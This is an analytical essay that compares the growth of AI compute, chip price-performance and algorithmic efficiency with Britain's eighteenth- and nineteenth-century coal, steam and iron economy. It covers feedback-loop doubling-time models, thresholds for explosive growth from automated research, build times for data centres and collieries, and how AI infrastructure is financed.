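If a developer adopts the Transformer and then uses ten times as much compute each year, its algorithmic efficiency relative to the LSTM rises every year without any new invention, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. That part of the growth would stop if the stock of chips were fixed. Historical estimates therefore probably overstate how fast algorithmic efficiency would grow in the software loop if AI researchers had to work with the chips they already had.

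*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026, argues that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the 2022 correction, have brought a total gain of probably less than 10×, or about 30% a year. Its main test is nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 and took $73 of computing to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. The essay attributes this 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware (6×), better learning algorithms (5×), code that uses the chips more fully (2.5×) and better data (8×).

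This division is a guess by someone who admits to having no experience training language models. But it is a useful check because performance is held at GPT-2's level, so growing scale can't inflate the result. If the hardware figure is right, software improvements of all kinds cut the cost about 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9× a year. Without better data and fuller use of chips, the gain would be only about 5-fold. Chip use can't rise past 100%, but it is less clear how much more could be gained by improving the data.

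### The falling price of a given score

Running a finished AI model, known as *inference*, has become cheaper even faster than training. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost fell 47% a quarter, or by a factor of 13 a year.

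In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The price of reaching a given score fell 75× a year just after a model first reached it, and 4.7× a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new capability before competitors catch up.

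If so, the 13× figure is too high as a measure of algorithmic progress. Prices can also fall because chips get cheaper, competition cuts profit margins or a company accepts losses to win customers. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (*The Price of Progress*, 2025) tried to separate these causes from algorithmic progress with data from April 2024 to October 2025. The price of a given score fell 5× to 10× a year. They then looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because competition should keep the price of running them close to the cost. After they also removed the fall in hardware prices, about 3× a year remained.

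This rate is close to the 2024 estimate for pretraining. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the two rates as agreeing and pools them with a third estimate, that the compute needed to classify images halves every 9 months. The similarity is weaker support than it looks, because training a model and running it are different tasks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the saving in running costs to distillation, in which a small model learns from a better teacher model. The small model can then replace a larger one, which lowers the price of a given score even if nobody has found a more efficient way to train the teacher.

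Buyers may not see such large savings. Zhu analysed posted prices for 3,208 models in *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) and found that quality-adjusted prices roughly halved in a year. Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model at each score, so one unusually cheap model can lower their figure, while Zhu's index follows the wider market. Gundlach and colleagues likewise found price declines smaller by almost a factor of two when they included models that weren't the best value of their time.

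Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because newer models generate much more text as they reason, which cancelled out the lower price of each word. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the yearly rate by two thirds.

### The two loops side by side

The table below matches each AI series with the closest one from the coal, steam and iron loop. For algorithmic efficiency, it uses a range of 2× to 10× a year, which covers most of the central estimates above.

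| Older loop | Doubling time | AI loop | Doubling time | AI faster by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal output, 1700–1831 | 39 years | Computing power of chips sold, since 2024 | 9 months | About 50 times |
| Duty of pumping engines, 1712 to the 1770s | About 30 years | Algorithmic efficiency | 4 to 12 months | 30 to 90 times |
| Engine power per pound of coal, 1770–1850 | About 30 years | Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.7 years | About 18 times |
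| Steam horsepower installed, 1760–1870 | 13 years | Installed AI compute, since 2019 | 8 to 10 months | 16 to 20 times |

**Coal and chips** are the loosest match. A chip works for years instead of being used up like coal, so it is more like an engine, and the AI loop's equivalent of coal is electricity. The chip figure also includes improvements in quality. A tonne of coal gave about as much heat in 1831 as in 1700, but a dollar's worth of chips does about 49% more computing each year. Excluding that gain, the real value of chip sales doubles about every 16 months, which is still about thirty times as fast as coal output did. People used most coal outside the loop of coal, steam and iron, and much of the world's AI compute likewise serves users rather than AI research.

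**Duty and algorithmic efficiency** both describe how much a user gets from a given input. But duty measures work in foot-pounds, a fixed unit, while algorithmic efficiency is measured with benchmarks made of questions somebody chose, and a model can improve on those without improving as much at useful work. Algorithmic efficiency also depends far more on scale, so a figure for the largest models may be badly wrong for small ones.

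Performance per dollar includes the price of the chip, but duty, the work an engine did per unit of coal, left out the price of the engine. The full yearly cost of a steam horsepower in a Lancashire cotton mill is a closer match to performance per dollar. That cost halved about every thirty years between 1830 and 1870, so chips still improved much faster than steam.

**Horsepower and installed compute** are the best match, since both measure the capacity of installed machines. The main difference is that a unit of computing power has become more useful, whereas one horsepower could lift no more water in 1870 than in 1760. In the year to late 2026, computing capacity grew 2.6×, while the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6×, according to Epoch AI.

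The figures also compare the two industries at different ages. Steam power was nearly fifty years old in 1760, when its series begins, while most of the AI figures cover only the past few years. Steam grew faster when it was new. Newcomen's engine of 1712 delivered roughly five horsepower, and Britain had about 5,000 horsepower of steam by 1760. That is ten doublings in 48 years, or about one every five years. Installed AI compute is growing six or seven times as fast as steam did in that early period, compared with 16 to 20 times as fast as steam did after 1760.

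## Feedback strength and cycle time, tested on the steam economy

A feedback loop can double quickly because each round adds a lot to output or because the rounds are short. If each round multiplies output by a factor *G* and takes *T* years, then

doubling time = T × ln 2 ÷ ln G

With *G* at 1.5, output doubles in 1.7 rounds, which is about 17 years if each round takes ten years and about 10 months if each takes six months.

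*G* depends on how much output goes back into the loop and on the *feedback strength*, the extra output that one round yields for each unit fed back. If a fifth of the output goes back in and each unit fed back yields 2.5 extra units, output grows by half in one round, so *G* is 1.5. The table gives the doubling time for several combinations.

| Growth per round | 10-year rounds | 1-year rounds | 6-month rounds |
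|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (G = 1.1) | 73 years | 7.3 years | 3.6 years |
| 50% (G = 1.5) | 17 years | 1.7 years | 10 months |
| 100% (G = 2) | 10 years | 1 year | 6 months |
| 300% (G = 4) | 5 years | 6 months | 3 months |

Halving the cycle time always halves the doubling time. Strengthening the feedback helps most when it starts out weak. Raising the growth per round from 10% to 20% cuts the doubling time from 7.3 rounds to 3.8, but raising it from 200% to 400% cuts it only from 0.63 rounds to 0.43.

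We can't tell how strong feedback is from the doubling time alone. Coal output doubled every 39 years before the 1830s, which fits both ten-year rounds of feedback that each added 19% and one-year rounds that each added 1.8%. To tell these apart, we need to know how much coal and iron went back into the loop and how much output they yielded.

### When growth accelerates

The rule assumes that *G* and *T* stay the same, so every doubling takes as long as the last. In a research loop, progress can change that pace. Better AI can speed it up by doing more research, but research has *diminishing returns*, meaning that each further improvement takes more effort than the one before, and this can slow it down.

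The number *r*, which is how many times a technology doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles, can summarise diminishing returns. Suppose AI does all the research on AI algorithms with a fixed stock of chips, and the pace of research is proportional to algorithmic efficiency. To double the total effort, the AI has to do as much research as everyone has done so far, so each doubling of effort takes twice as much research as the one before.

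If *r* is 1, algorithmic efficiency has also doubled, so the AI works twice as fast and the next doubling of effort takes as long as the last. If *r* is 2, efficiency has quadrupled and the next doubling takes half as long. If *r* is 0.5, efficiency has grown only 1.4 times, and the next doubling takes 1.4 times as long. Growth therefore accelerates only if *r* is above 1.

With *r* at 2, each doubling of effort takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into twice the time the first one took. Economists call this a *singularity*, a finite date at which the quantity in the model becomes infinite. A real technology would reach some other limit first.

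*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to a network of technologies that help to improve one another. Growth can accelerate in such a network even if it would not in any single technology alone. Suppose each doubling of either algorithmic efficiency or chip performance makes possible enough research to improve each of them by 0.6 of a doubling. Alone, either technology's growth would slow, because 0.6 is less than 1. But if both double, each gains 0.6 of a doubling from its own progress and 0.6 from the other's, for a total of 1.2, so growth accelerates.

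For a larger network, these numbers form a square matrix with a row and a column for each technology, and growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is above 1. Once the technologies advance in steady proportions, the size of the improvements is multiplied by this eigenvalue each round. Davidson and colleagues also include an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive in their model if the technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

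They calculate that to reach that point, AI would have to take over 13% of tasks if it automates the same share in every sector, 17% if it automates only software and hardware research, and 20% if it automates only hardware research. Automating all software research and nothing else brings growth only to the edge of acceleration.

A simplified version of the model gives the same figures. If AI does a share *f* of the research tasks, doubling AI labour adds *f* of a doubling to research effort. Each doubling of research effort improves the technology by *r* doublings, so the total improvement is *f* × *r* doublings. The threshold is where *f* × *r* equals 1. A threshold of 20% for hardware research therefore implies that *r* is 5, so chips have improved about five times as fast as research effort has grown. The values of *f* × *r* for hardware and software add together, because the amount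 of AI labour depends on chip performance multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

| Where AI automates tasks | Combined *r* | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware research | 5 | 1 ÷ 5 = 20% |
| Software and hardware research | 5 + 1 = 6 | 1 ÷ 6 = 17% |
| Every sector | About 7.5 | 1 ÷ 7.5 = 13% |
| Software research | 1 | 1 ÷ 1 = 100% |

Software alone is at the threshold because its *r* is about 1. Even with full automation, the AI speeds up only as fast as further improvements get harder to find. The extra 1.5 in the row for every sector comes from other research and from the economic loop.

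A little automation in other sectors is then enough to produce a singularity. In one simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and the singularity occurs within six years. In the simplified version, software contributes 1 and the other sectors contribute 5% of 6.5, for a total of about 1.3.

This result is sensitive to the value for software. If *r* were 0.6 instead of 1, the total would be about 0.9 and growth would slow. The value for hardware comes from a period of rapid improvement in chips and could fall as chips approach physical limits. The threshold also leaves out cycle time. A loop slightly above the threshold accelerates, but if each round includes building a chip factory, the acceleration could take decades to become noticeable.

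In this model, a task counts as automated only if more computing power gets more of it done without more people. Using a computer for the task is not enough, so the low threshold for hardware research is consistent with engineers having used computers to design chips for decades without setting off an explosion. The tasks that remain can also hold up the research, and Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds despite such bottlenecks only if AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

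### How much coal and iron went back into the loop

Steam engines did no research, so the automated share of research in the model was close to zero. A better engine helped engineers invent the next one only indirectly, for instance by giving them a working machine to study and more money to spend. The feedback loop that could have been strong was the material one, in which coal and iron helped produce more coal and iron.

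The table estimates how much coal all fixed steam engines burned, using Kanefsky's figures for horsepower and Crafts's for fuel use. The fuel use figure for 1800 is between those for Newcomen and Watt engines. The estimates assume engines ran at full power for 4,000 hours a year, or about 13 hours a day for 300 days. The coal output estimates for 1760 and 1800 assume steady growth between 1700 and 1831.

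| Year | Horsepower | Coal per horsepower-hour | Coal burned, million tonnes | Share of coal output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 30 lb | 0.3 | 3% |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 20 lb | 1.3 | 7% |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 12.5 lb | 3.6 | 12% |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 5 lb | 18.7 | 18% |

The last row compares the coal burned in 1870 with output in 1867. These shares could easily be wrong by half. Bottomley assumes that factory engines usually worked at 80% of capacity and most others at 60%, which would lower the 1870 estimate to about an eighth of output. Bottomley's higher count of engines would raise it to more than a quarter. Either way, engines burned a small part of Britain's coal in the eighteenth century.

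By 1870, most of that steam power was in cotton mills and other factories, outside the loop. Coal mines had about 500,000 of the 2,065,000 horsepower in Kanefsky's total. If mine engines used fuel at the average rate, they burned about 4% of the coal Britain mined.

Mining accounts give a similar figure. Clark and Jacks estimate that coal burned for pumping or given to workers made up 6% of mining costs. These costs include rent and the return on capital, so they roughly equal the value of the coal sold. The share by weight was probably somewhat higher, since mines could burn small or dirty coal that fetched a low price.

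The share can also be calculated from the engines' performance. In 1769 the engineer John Smeaton examined fifteen engines around Newcastle. According to *A treatise on the cornish pumping engine (Appendix G)*, their average duty was 5.59 million foot-pounds per bushel of coal. If a bushel weighed 84 pounds, a ton of coal could lift about 200 tons of water out of a pit 100 metres deep. A mine that pumped ten tons of water for every ton of coal it raised would have burned about 5% of its coal.

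Most coal instead supplied heat. English households burned about 22 million tons a year by the 1860s, according to Clark and Jacks. London was the world's leading coal market in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, and *Industrial coal consumption in early modern London* (2016) finds that its homes used more coal than its industry did. *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels* points out that coal had overtaken firewood as England's main fuel by the early seventeenth century. That was about a hundred years before Newcomen's engine.

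Ironmaking used more coal than pumping did. Madureira (2012), in *The iron industry energy transition*, estimates that British ironworks around 1800 used 8 to 9 tonnes of coke for each tonne of wrought iron bars. Assuming each tonne of coke took two tonnes of coal to make, turning all 180,000 tonnes of Britain's pig iron into bars without waste would have used about 3 million tonnes of coal, a sixth of estimated coal output in 1800. The true share was lower because foundries cast much of the pig iron directly into goods.

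Only a little of the iron went into engines. Around 1800, engine builders were adding about 1,700 horsepower a year. If each horsepower took a tonne of iron, including the boiler and pumps, this would have used 1% of Britain's pig iron. In 1870 they were adding about 130,000 horsepower a year, which at the same rate would have taken iron equal to about 3% of the output of puddled wrought iron. Replacing worn-out engines might have doubled these shares.

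Mines used more iron than engine builders did. Clark and Jacks assign 2% of mining costs to iron supplies and assume that iron made up a tenth of the cost of a mine's capital goods, which adds about another 2%. At round prices of 8 shillings a ton for coal and £8 a ton for iron, a mine that spent 4% of its revenue on iron would have bought one ton of iron for every 500 tons of coal. For the whole coal industry in 1831, that comes to about 63,000 tonnes, less than a tenth of Britain's iron output.

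Iron furnaces did not yet rely much on steam engines either. Kitsikopoulos finds that Newcomen engines were less common at furnaces than at coal mines before the last quarter of the eighteenth century. Waterwheels still supplied much of the air, so better engines couldn't have made iron much cheaper.

Coal and iron together made up about a tenth of mining costs. If both prices had halved, mining costs would have fallen by about 5%. Cheaper coal would then have made pumping cheaper, saving only another 0.3%. Mining costs were mostly wages, rent and returns on capital, so the loop could do little more to lower them.

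### How quickly an engine repaid its coal

Cost shares can understate how much an engine contributed to a flooded mine's output. The owner might spend only a few per cent of revenue on pumping, but without it there might be no coal to sell. A better measure of feedback strength in such a mine is how long the engine had to run before the mine produced as much coal as was used to make the engine's iron.

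If we assume that a 20-horsepower engine contained 20 tonnes of iron, making that iron would have taken 340 tonnes of coal, at 8.5 tonnes of coke per tonne of iron and two tonnes of coal per tonne of coke. This estimate is probably too high, because the cylinder and pipes were cast iron and didn't need to go through the forge.

Suppose the engine drained a seam that yielded 10,000 tonnes of coal a year. An inefficient Newcomen engine running almost day and night would have burned about 2,200 tonnes of it, leaving a surplus of 7,800 tonnes a year, or 150 tonnes a week. **This surplus would have taken just over two weeks to replace the coal used to make the engine's iron.** With three times as much iron in the engine and half the surplus, it would have taken about three months.

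A shortage of coal for making iron didn't set the pace of growth. Suppose a full round took ten years, including the time to build an engine and open a new mine. If the engine then ran for ten years, it would have supplied enough coal to make the iron for about 230 more engines. With *G* at roughly 230 and *T* at ten years, the doubling-time rule implies that coal output would have doubled every 15 months on average, but it actually doubled every 39 years.

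The payback in money was much slower. The engine at Griff saved about £750 a year compared with horses, so if it cost £1,500, it took two years to pay for itself. The best coal cost about 4.5 shillings a ton to mine in the 1740s, so 340 tonnes would have cost only about £75. Most of an engine's price went on other things, including skilled work and transport.

Even the return in money couldn't continue indefinitely. Once an engine had drained a mine, a second one would have raised little or no extra coal. To expand further, the owner needed more miners, deeper shafts and more customers. The feedback was very strong for the first engine at a flooded pit but then fell sharply, so it didn't produce explosive growth.

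A new AI training method can also quickly save as much compute as it took to find. Suppose a developer uses as much compute on experiments as on one training run and finds a method that halves the compute needed for each later run. Two later runs then save as much compute as the experiments used. The developer can use the method in every later run, whereas an engine drained only the mine where it stood. But the same method can't halve the compute again, so the next reduction needs a new discovery.

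### Whether the loop drove Britain's growth

Historians disagree about how much coal and steam contributed to the industrial revolution. They disagree about both whether growth could have continued without coal and how much coal and steam added to growth in a given period. Coal could have been necessary for continued growth even if coal and steam added little to it in a given period.

Wrigley gives coal a near-central role in England's growth and compares England with the Netherlands, which had gone through many of the same changes about a century earlier. About 40% of Dutch workers were in agriculture in the 1670s, the same share as in England in 1800. In 1700, 34% of the Dutch population lived in towns of at least 5,000 people, more than in England a century later. But the Dutch economy then stagnated, and the urban share fell to just under 30% by 1800. England kept growing because, Wrigley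 argues, coal freed it from the limits of what its land could grow.

Iron production illustrates that limit. Economics Observatory cites Wrigley's estimate that covering half of Britain with woodland for charcoal would have supported at most 1.25 million tonnes of iron a year. Britain was making twice as much by 1850. It could have imported some of the rest, but it couldn't have made that much iron with its own charcoal.

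The comparison with the Netherlands is weaker evidence that coal was enough for sustained growth. Clark and Jacks point out that coal shipped from the River Tyne cost little more in the Netherlands than in most of southern England. If coal at that price had been enough, the Dutch economy should have kept growing too.

The economic historian Robert Allen gives a more specific explanation, in which Britain needed high wages as well as cheap coal to make the steam engine worth developing. A machine that burns coal to save labour is more likely to pay for itself where labour is expensive and coal is cheap. This could explain why a country that could import coal still had less reason to develop the engine.

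Economics Observatory describes a study by Alan Fernihough and Kevin O'Rourke of 2,180 European cities between 1300 and 1900. They found no relationship between a city's growth and its distance from a coalfield before 1750, but cities near coalfields grew much faster afterwards. This is good evidence that coal affected where people and industry went. It is weaker evidence that coal increased Europe's total growth, because some of those people and businesses might otherwise have settled in other cities.

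Clark and Jacks reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Wrigley. Coal output rose twelvefold between the 1740s and the 1860s, but the inflation-adjusted price of coal at the mine rose only moderately. Better technology may have offset the rising cost of deeper mining, or there may have been plenty of coal that miners could always have extracted at about the same cost. Prices and output alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

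Clark and Jacks therefore looked at more than 200 leases in north-east England to see what mine operators paid landowners for their coal. If landowners had expected deeper coal to cost much more, they would have expected coal prices to rise. The owner of an easily mined seam could then have left it in the ground and sold it later. Waiting pays if

expected (price − mining cost) next year ≥ (price − mining cost) this year × (1 + interest rate)

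Operators would have had to pay high rents to persuade such owners to let them mine right away. Clark and Jacks simulated a coalfield with steeply rising costs and found that rents in the 1740s should have been about 42% of the price of coal at Newcastle. Actual rents were about a tenth as high. A cartel of mine owners also paid £300 a year to keep one colliery near the Tyne closed from 1734 to 1776. It wouldn't have needed to pay if the owner had already expected to gain by waiting.

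Clark and Jacks estimate from costs and prices that productivity in coal mining grew 0.1% a year between the 1760s and 1860s, compared with 0.9% in iron and steel and 3.1% in cotton textiles. Coal mining averaged 1.6% of the economy, so without any productivity growth in coal mining, total output in the 1860s would have been only 0.2% lower.

The low rents are good evidence that landowners didn't expect costs to rise sharply, but it's less clear why. They may have expected engines and mining methods to keep improving, which would fit Flinn's view that technical advances held costs down. Clark and Jacks also describe their productivity estimate as a lower bound, because it assumes that coal seams were no harder to work in the 1860s than in the 1740s.

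Clark and Jacks may be right about costs after 1740, but mines already had Newcomen engines by then. Their method shows that coal output could probably have grown with the technology of the 1740s, which included the steam pump, but not that it could have grown with horses and waterwheels alone.

Clark and Jacks also estimate the cost of having no British coal. If Britain had imported all its coal from a nearby country, the extra transport would have cost about 3.9% of national income. If Europe had had no coal at all, heating homes with imported wood would have cost up to another 2% of national income by the 1860s, and industry would have lost at least another 4%. Replacing the household coal with English firewood would have taken 25 million acres, almost all the farmland in England.

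These losses are large but not enough to stop economic growth. They are also uncertain, as Clark and Jacks acknowledge, because such heavy demand for wood would have raised its price. The calculation assumes that the rest of the economy would have developed in much the same way, which Wrigley disputes.

Estimates for the steam engine use a different method, *social savings*, which compares the cost of using a technology with the cost of doing the same work with the next-best alternative. If steam costs a mill £20 a year per horsepower and water would cost £25, the social saving is £5 per horsepower. Bottomley reports Nick von Tunzelmann's calculation that replacing every fixed steam engine in Britain in 1800 would have cost only 0.2% of national income.

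Crafts extended the calculation to later periods and found that the steam power adopted between 1800 and 1830 saved 0.02% of national income, compared with 0.3% for 1830 to 1850 and 1.2% for 1850 to 1870. Even in the last period, fixed steam engines added at most 0.06 percentage points to annual productivity growth. Von Tunzelmann likewise found that until 1847 steam had only minor effects on the wider economy, including through the engine industry's demand for iron.

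Bottomley replies that these studies count too few engines and assume too readily that water or wind could have replaced them. The engine count matters less than the assumption about substitutes. If Britain had 60% more steam power in 1870 than Crafts assumed, and each horsepower saved the same amount, his estimate of 1.2% would rise to about 1.9%.

The alternatives to steam matter more. A mill beside a fast river might have lost little by using water, but a deep mine far from a river would have needed horses, which at Griff cost six times as much to run as the steam engine. Some mines would have closed, and other businesses would never have opened. Bottomley finds that even in Suffolk, a farming county with no mines, some work needed steam power. A social savings estimate that assumes the same output from a different power source leaves out these losses.

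The historian Joel Mokyr gives knowledge a larger role and argues that the industrial revolution didn't depend on coal. The history of cotton textiles partly supports this. Clark and Jacks estimate that output per head in the 1860s would have been at least 23% lower without the advances in textiles. Those advances depended on new machines and methods, many of which could run on water power, and energy was a small part of the cost of making cloth.

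Knowledge also shaped the coal economy. Ironmasters had to learn to smelt with coke and then to make wrought iron without charcoal, and Madureira treats these advances as largely independent of steam engine improvements. He argues that steam at first benefited from markets that were already growing, and began to raise coal use sharply only after high-pressure engines and better boilers came into use. He places the turning point for the whole economy in the 1840s.

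The evidence is consistent with steam adding modestly to growth before about 1830 and increasingly afterwards, when engines also began to burn a substantial share of Britain's coal. Coal probably mattered much earlier, mainly as a source of heat. Wrigley may therefore be right that growth would eventually have stalled without coal, even if Crafts is right that steam engines added little to growth in any one year before 1850.

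## Building mines, furnaces and engines, and building chips, data centres and power

British mine owners and ironmasters usually needed one to ten years to build a colliery, a furnace or an engine. AI companies and their suppliers need one to five years to build a data centre, a power plant or a chip factory. These building times are fairly close, but the AI loop doubles at least 16 times as fast because AI companies start far more projects at once. They can do this only because investors put up far more money than the companies earn.

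### Collieries, furnaces and engines

A deep colliery took the longest to build, and its owners couldn't tell in advance how long. The Hetton Coal Company started sinking a shaft in County Durham in December 1820 and shipped its first coal in November 1822, after also laying an eight-mile railway to Sunderland. At nearby Murton the sinkers struck quicksand, and the work took from 1838 to 1843 and cost more than £250,000. At Monkwearmouth the owners began in 1826 and had no coal to sell until 1835. These shafts were unusually hard to sink because they had to pass through waterlogged limestone. Shallow pits took much less time.

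Ironworks were quicker to build. Nine partners founded the Dowlais works in South Wales in 1759 with £4,000, and had a furnace running the next year. The Carron Company in Scotland also began in 1759, with £12,000, and lit its first furnace at the end of 1760. Expanding cost much more than starting, and by 1773 Carron's capital was £150,000.

A Watt engine took about a year to go from order to operation. Boulton and Watt, the partnership that sold the engines, at first made only a few precision parts, such as the valves. The customer bought the cylinder from John Wilkinson, supplied the timber and other ironwork, and paid for the engine house. Samuel Whitbread ordered an engine for his London brewery in 1784 and had it working in 1785, at a cost of roughly £1,000.

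A mine owner who needed an engine to sink a deep shaft had to wait first for the engine and then for the shaft. Including the time to open up the seam, one full round of the loop took perhaps three to ten years.

### Partners, profits and the 5% limit

Most of the money came from partners and profits. The Bubble Act of 1720 made it hard to form companies with tradable shares, and each partner was liable for all of a firm's debts, so people tended to invest with relatives and friends. Once a works made money, the partners reinvested much of the profit. A firm that earned 15% a year on its capital and reinvested everything would double in size in five years. The iron industry as a whole doubled its output about every 12 years, which required its capital to grow by only about 6% a year.

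Borrowing was harder. From 1714 until 1854 the usury laws barred private lenders from charging more than 5% interest, but the government was exempt. In 1797, during the war with France, its 3% bonds sold for about half their face value, so a buyer earned around 6%. Few people would lend to an ironmaster at 5% when the state paid more and was less likely to default. The limit didn't apply to a partner's share of the profits, which was another reason to take on partners instead of debt.

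The economic historian Jeffrey Williamson argued that war borrowing displaced private investment pound for pound and held back Britain's growth. Critics reply that interest rates, after inflation, didn't rise as they should have if capital had been so scarce. Iron output doesn't fit Williamson's theory well either. It doubled every 11 or 12 years between 1788 and 1815, mostly in wartime, and grew no faster in the peace that followed. But the army and navy were buying iron, so their demand may have hidden the damage to investment.

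Suppliers also helped their customers to pay. For a pumping engine, Boulton and Watt usually charged a third of the money it saved on coal each year compared with a Newcomen engine. When Cornish mines ran short of money, Matthew Boulton and some of his associates bought shares in them, partly to keep their customers in business.

### Why old engines and waterwheels lasted

An owner who already had an engine would replace it only if the full cost of the new one, including the purchase price, was lower than the running cost of the old one. A 20-horsepower Newcomen engine running 4,000 hours a year would burn about 1,070 tons of coal. A Watt engine doing the same work would burn about 450, a saving of 620 tons. If the new engine cost £1,500 and the owner needed 10% a year to cover interest and wear, it had to save £150 a year after Boulton and Watt had taken their third of the saving.

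At a colliery burning waste coal worth 2 shillings a ton, the owner would have kept about £40 of the saving and lost money on the change. In Cornwall, where coal cost 16 shillings a ton, an owner would have kept about £330. Coal mines therefore kept their Newcomen engines and even bought new ones. The colliery at Elsecar in Yorkshire installed one in 1795, a quarter of a century after Watt's patent, and ran it until 1923.

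Waterwheels were even harder to displace because they burned no fuel. Once a mill owner had paid for the dam and the wheel, steam had to compete with power that cost little more than repairs. Whitbread's Watt engine was also slow to be replaced, and stayed in use until 1887. This slow replacement helps explain why the average engine lagged so far behind the best.

Computer chips wear out and become outdated much sooner, but owners face the same choice. In 2026 they had good reason to keep old chips running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% that year, and that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's first large data centre, Colossus 1, and part of its second. Keeping an old chip adds to the supply of computing power, and delays the installation of new ones only where a data centre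 has run out of electricity or space.

### Data centres, chip factories and power plants

Epoch AI estimates that it takes about 2.1 years to build a data centre that draws a gigawatt, enough electricity for roughly a million American homes. Build times for the sites in its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* range from 1 to 3.6 years. The 1-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2.

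These figures leave out the early stages. Epoch AI counts from when satellite images or permits show that land clearing has begun. By then the developer has found a site and usually secured a promise of electricity, which alone can take years where the grid has no spare capacity.

Building times also grow with ambition. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from September 2025, estimates how long a developer must wait at each level of spending:

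| Spending on compute | What the developer waits for | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | A data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

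Building or upgrading chip factories is the slowest step. An upgrade requires new equipment, largely from the Dutch company ASML, whose lithography machines use light to print circuits onto silicon. ASML takes 12 to 18 months to deliver, and the chipmaker then needs time to install the equipment and learn to make chips with few defects. A new factory also needs permits and a building. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC expected construction alone to take about three years in Arizona. Even in a finished factory, a batch of advanced chips takes about 90 days to make.

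Memory factories are no quicker to build. The American company Micron broke ground on one in Idaho in 2022 and planned its first output for 2027. AI chips need large amounts of fast memory, and demand for it exceeded supply in 2026.

Building power plants takes about as long as building data centres. Epoch AI allows two to three years for a very large power plant, near the low end of the two to six years that large American plants have taken. Developers often choose natural gas, partly because gas plants are fairly quick to build, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

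Transformers, which change the voltage of the electricity supply, and gas turbines have waiting lists of several years. Buyers spend most of that time waiting for earlier orders to be filled. *The AI industrial explosion, part 3*, which calculates how fast an automated economy could grow, points out that a power transformer takes about three months to make. If manufacturers added capacity, the wait for one could shrink towards three months. But they would have to build factories first, and they will hesitate if they think the boom could end before the factories pay for themselves.

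The same hesitation slows the supply of chips. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* calculates that Nvidia's earnings for 2025 alone could have paid for the previous three years of TSMC's capital spending. The industry had the money for more chip factories, but someone had to commit it years before knowing how many chips buyers would want.

### Nine times as much under construction

The machines in the two loops aren't close equivalents, but their building times are of the same order:

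| Older loop | Time to build | AI loop | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep colliery | 2 to 9 years | Gigawatt data centre | 1 to 3.6 years |
| Ironworks with one furnace | About 1 year | New advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |
| Watt engine | About 1 year | Lithography machine | 12 to 18 months |

An industry can double faster than it can build, provided it starts enough projects early. If capacity grows by a factor *g* each year and each project takes *T* years, the projects already under way must equal

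g^T − 1

times the capacity now in use. British coal output grew 1.8% a year before the 1830s. With five years to open a colliery, the mines under construction had to equal about 9% of existing capacity. OpenAI's data centre power tripled in both 2024 and 2025. At that rate, and with 2.1 years to build, the projects under way must equal about *nine times* existing capacity.

The true figure is lower, because large sites open in stages and OpenAI can rent existing buildings. But its plans are on that scale. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and expected a "low double-digit" number in 2027. If that means 12, construction of most of the extra ten gigawatts had to start by about the end of 2025.

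A long building time therefore becomes a problem of money. A coal owner could pay for an extra 9% out of profits, but nobody can pay for nine times their own size that way.

Waiting also makes it harder to find out whether the spending was wise. Epoch AI argues that investors will expand in steps, checking the returns from one before paying for the next, and that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait, though the same article later puts the figure at eight months. Epoch AI concludes that a developer on course to own a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030 would instead get there around 2035.

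So far this slowdown hasn't happened. The forecast assumed that OpenAI's compute was growing 2.2× a year. Since then OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Investors have also provided money before seeing the returns, as Anthropic's borrowing shows.

### Whether the money could run out

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. At the time, its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026.

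About $34.5 billion of this pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. The largest part of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected debt pays 8.5%, a higher rate partly because its lenders are also repaid last.

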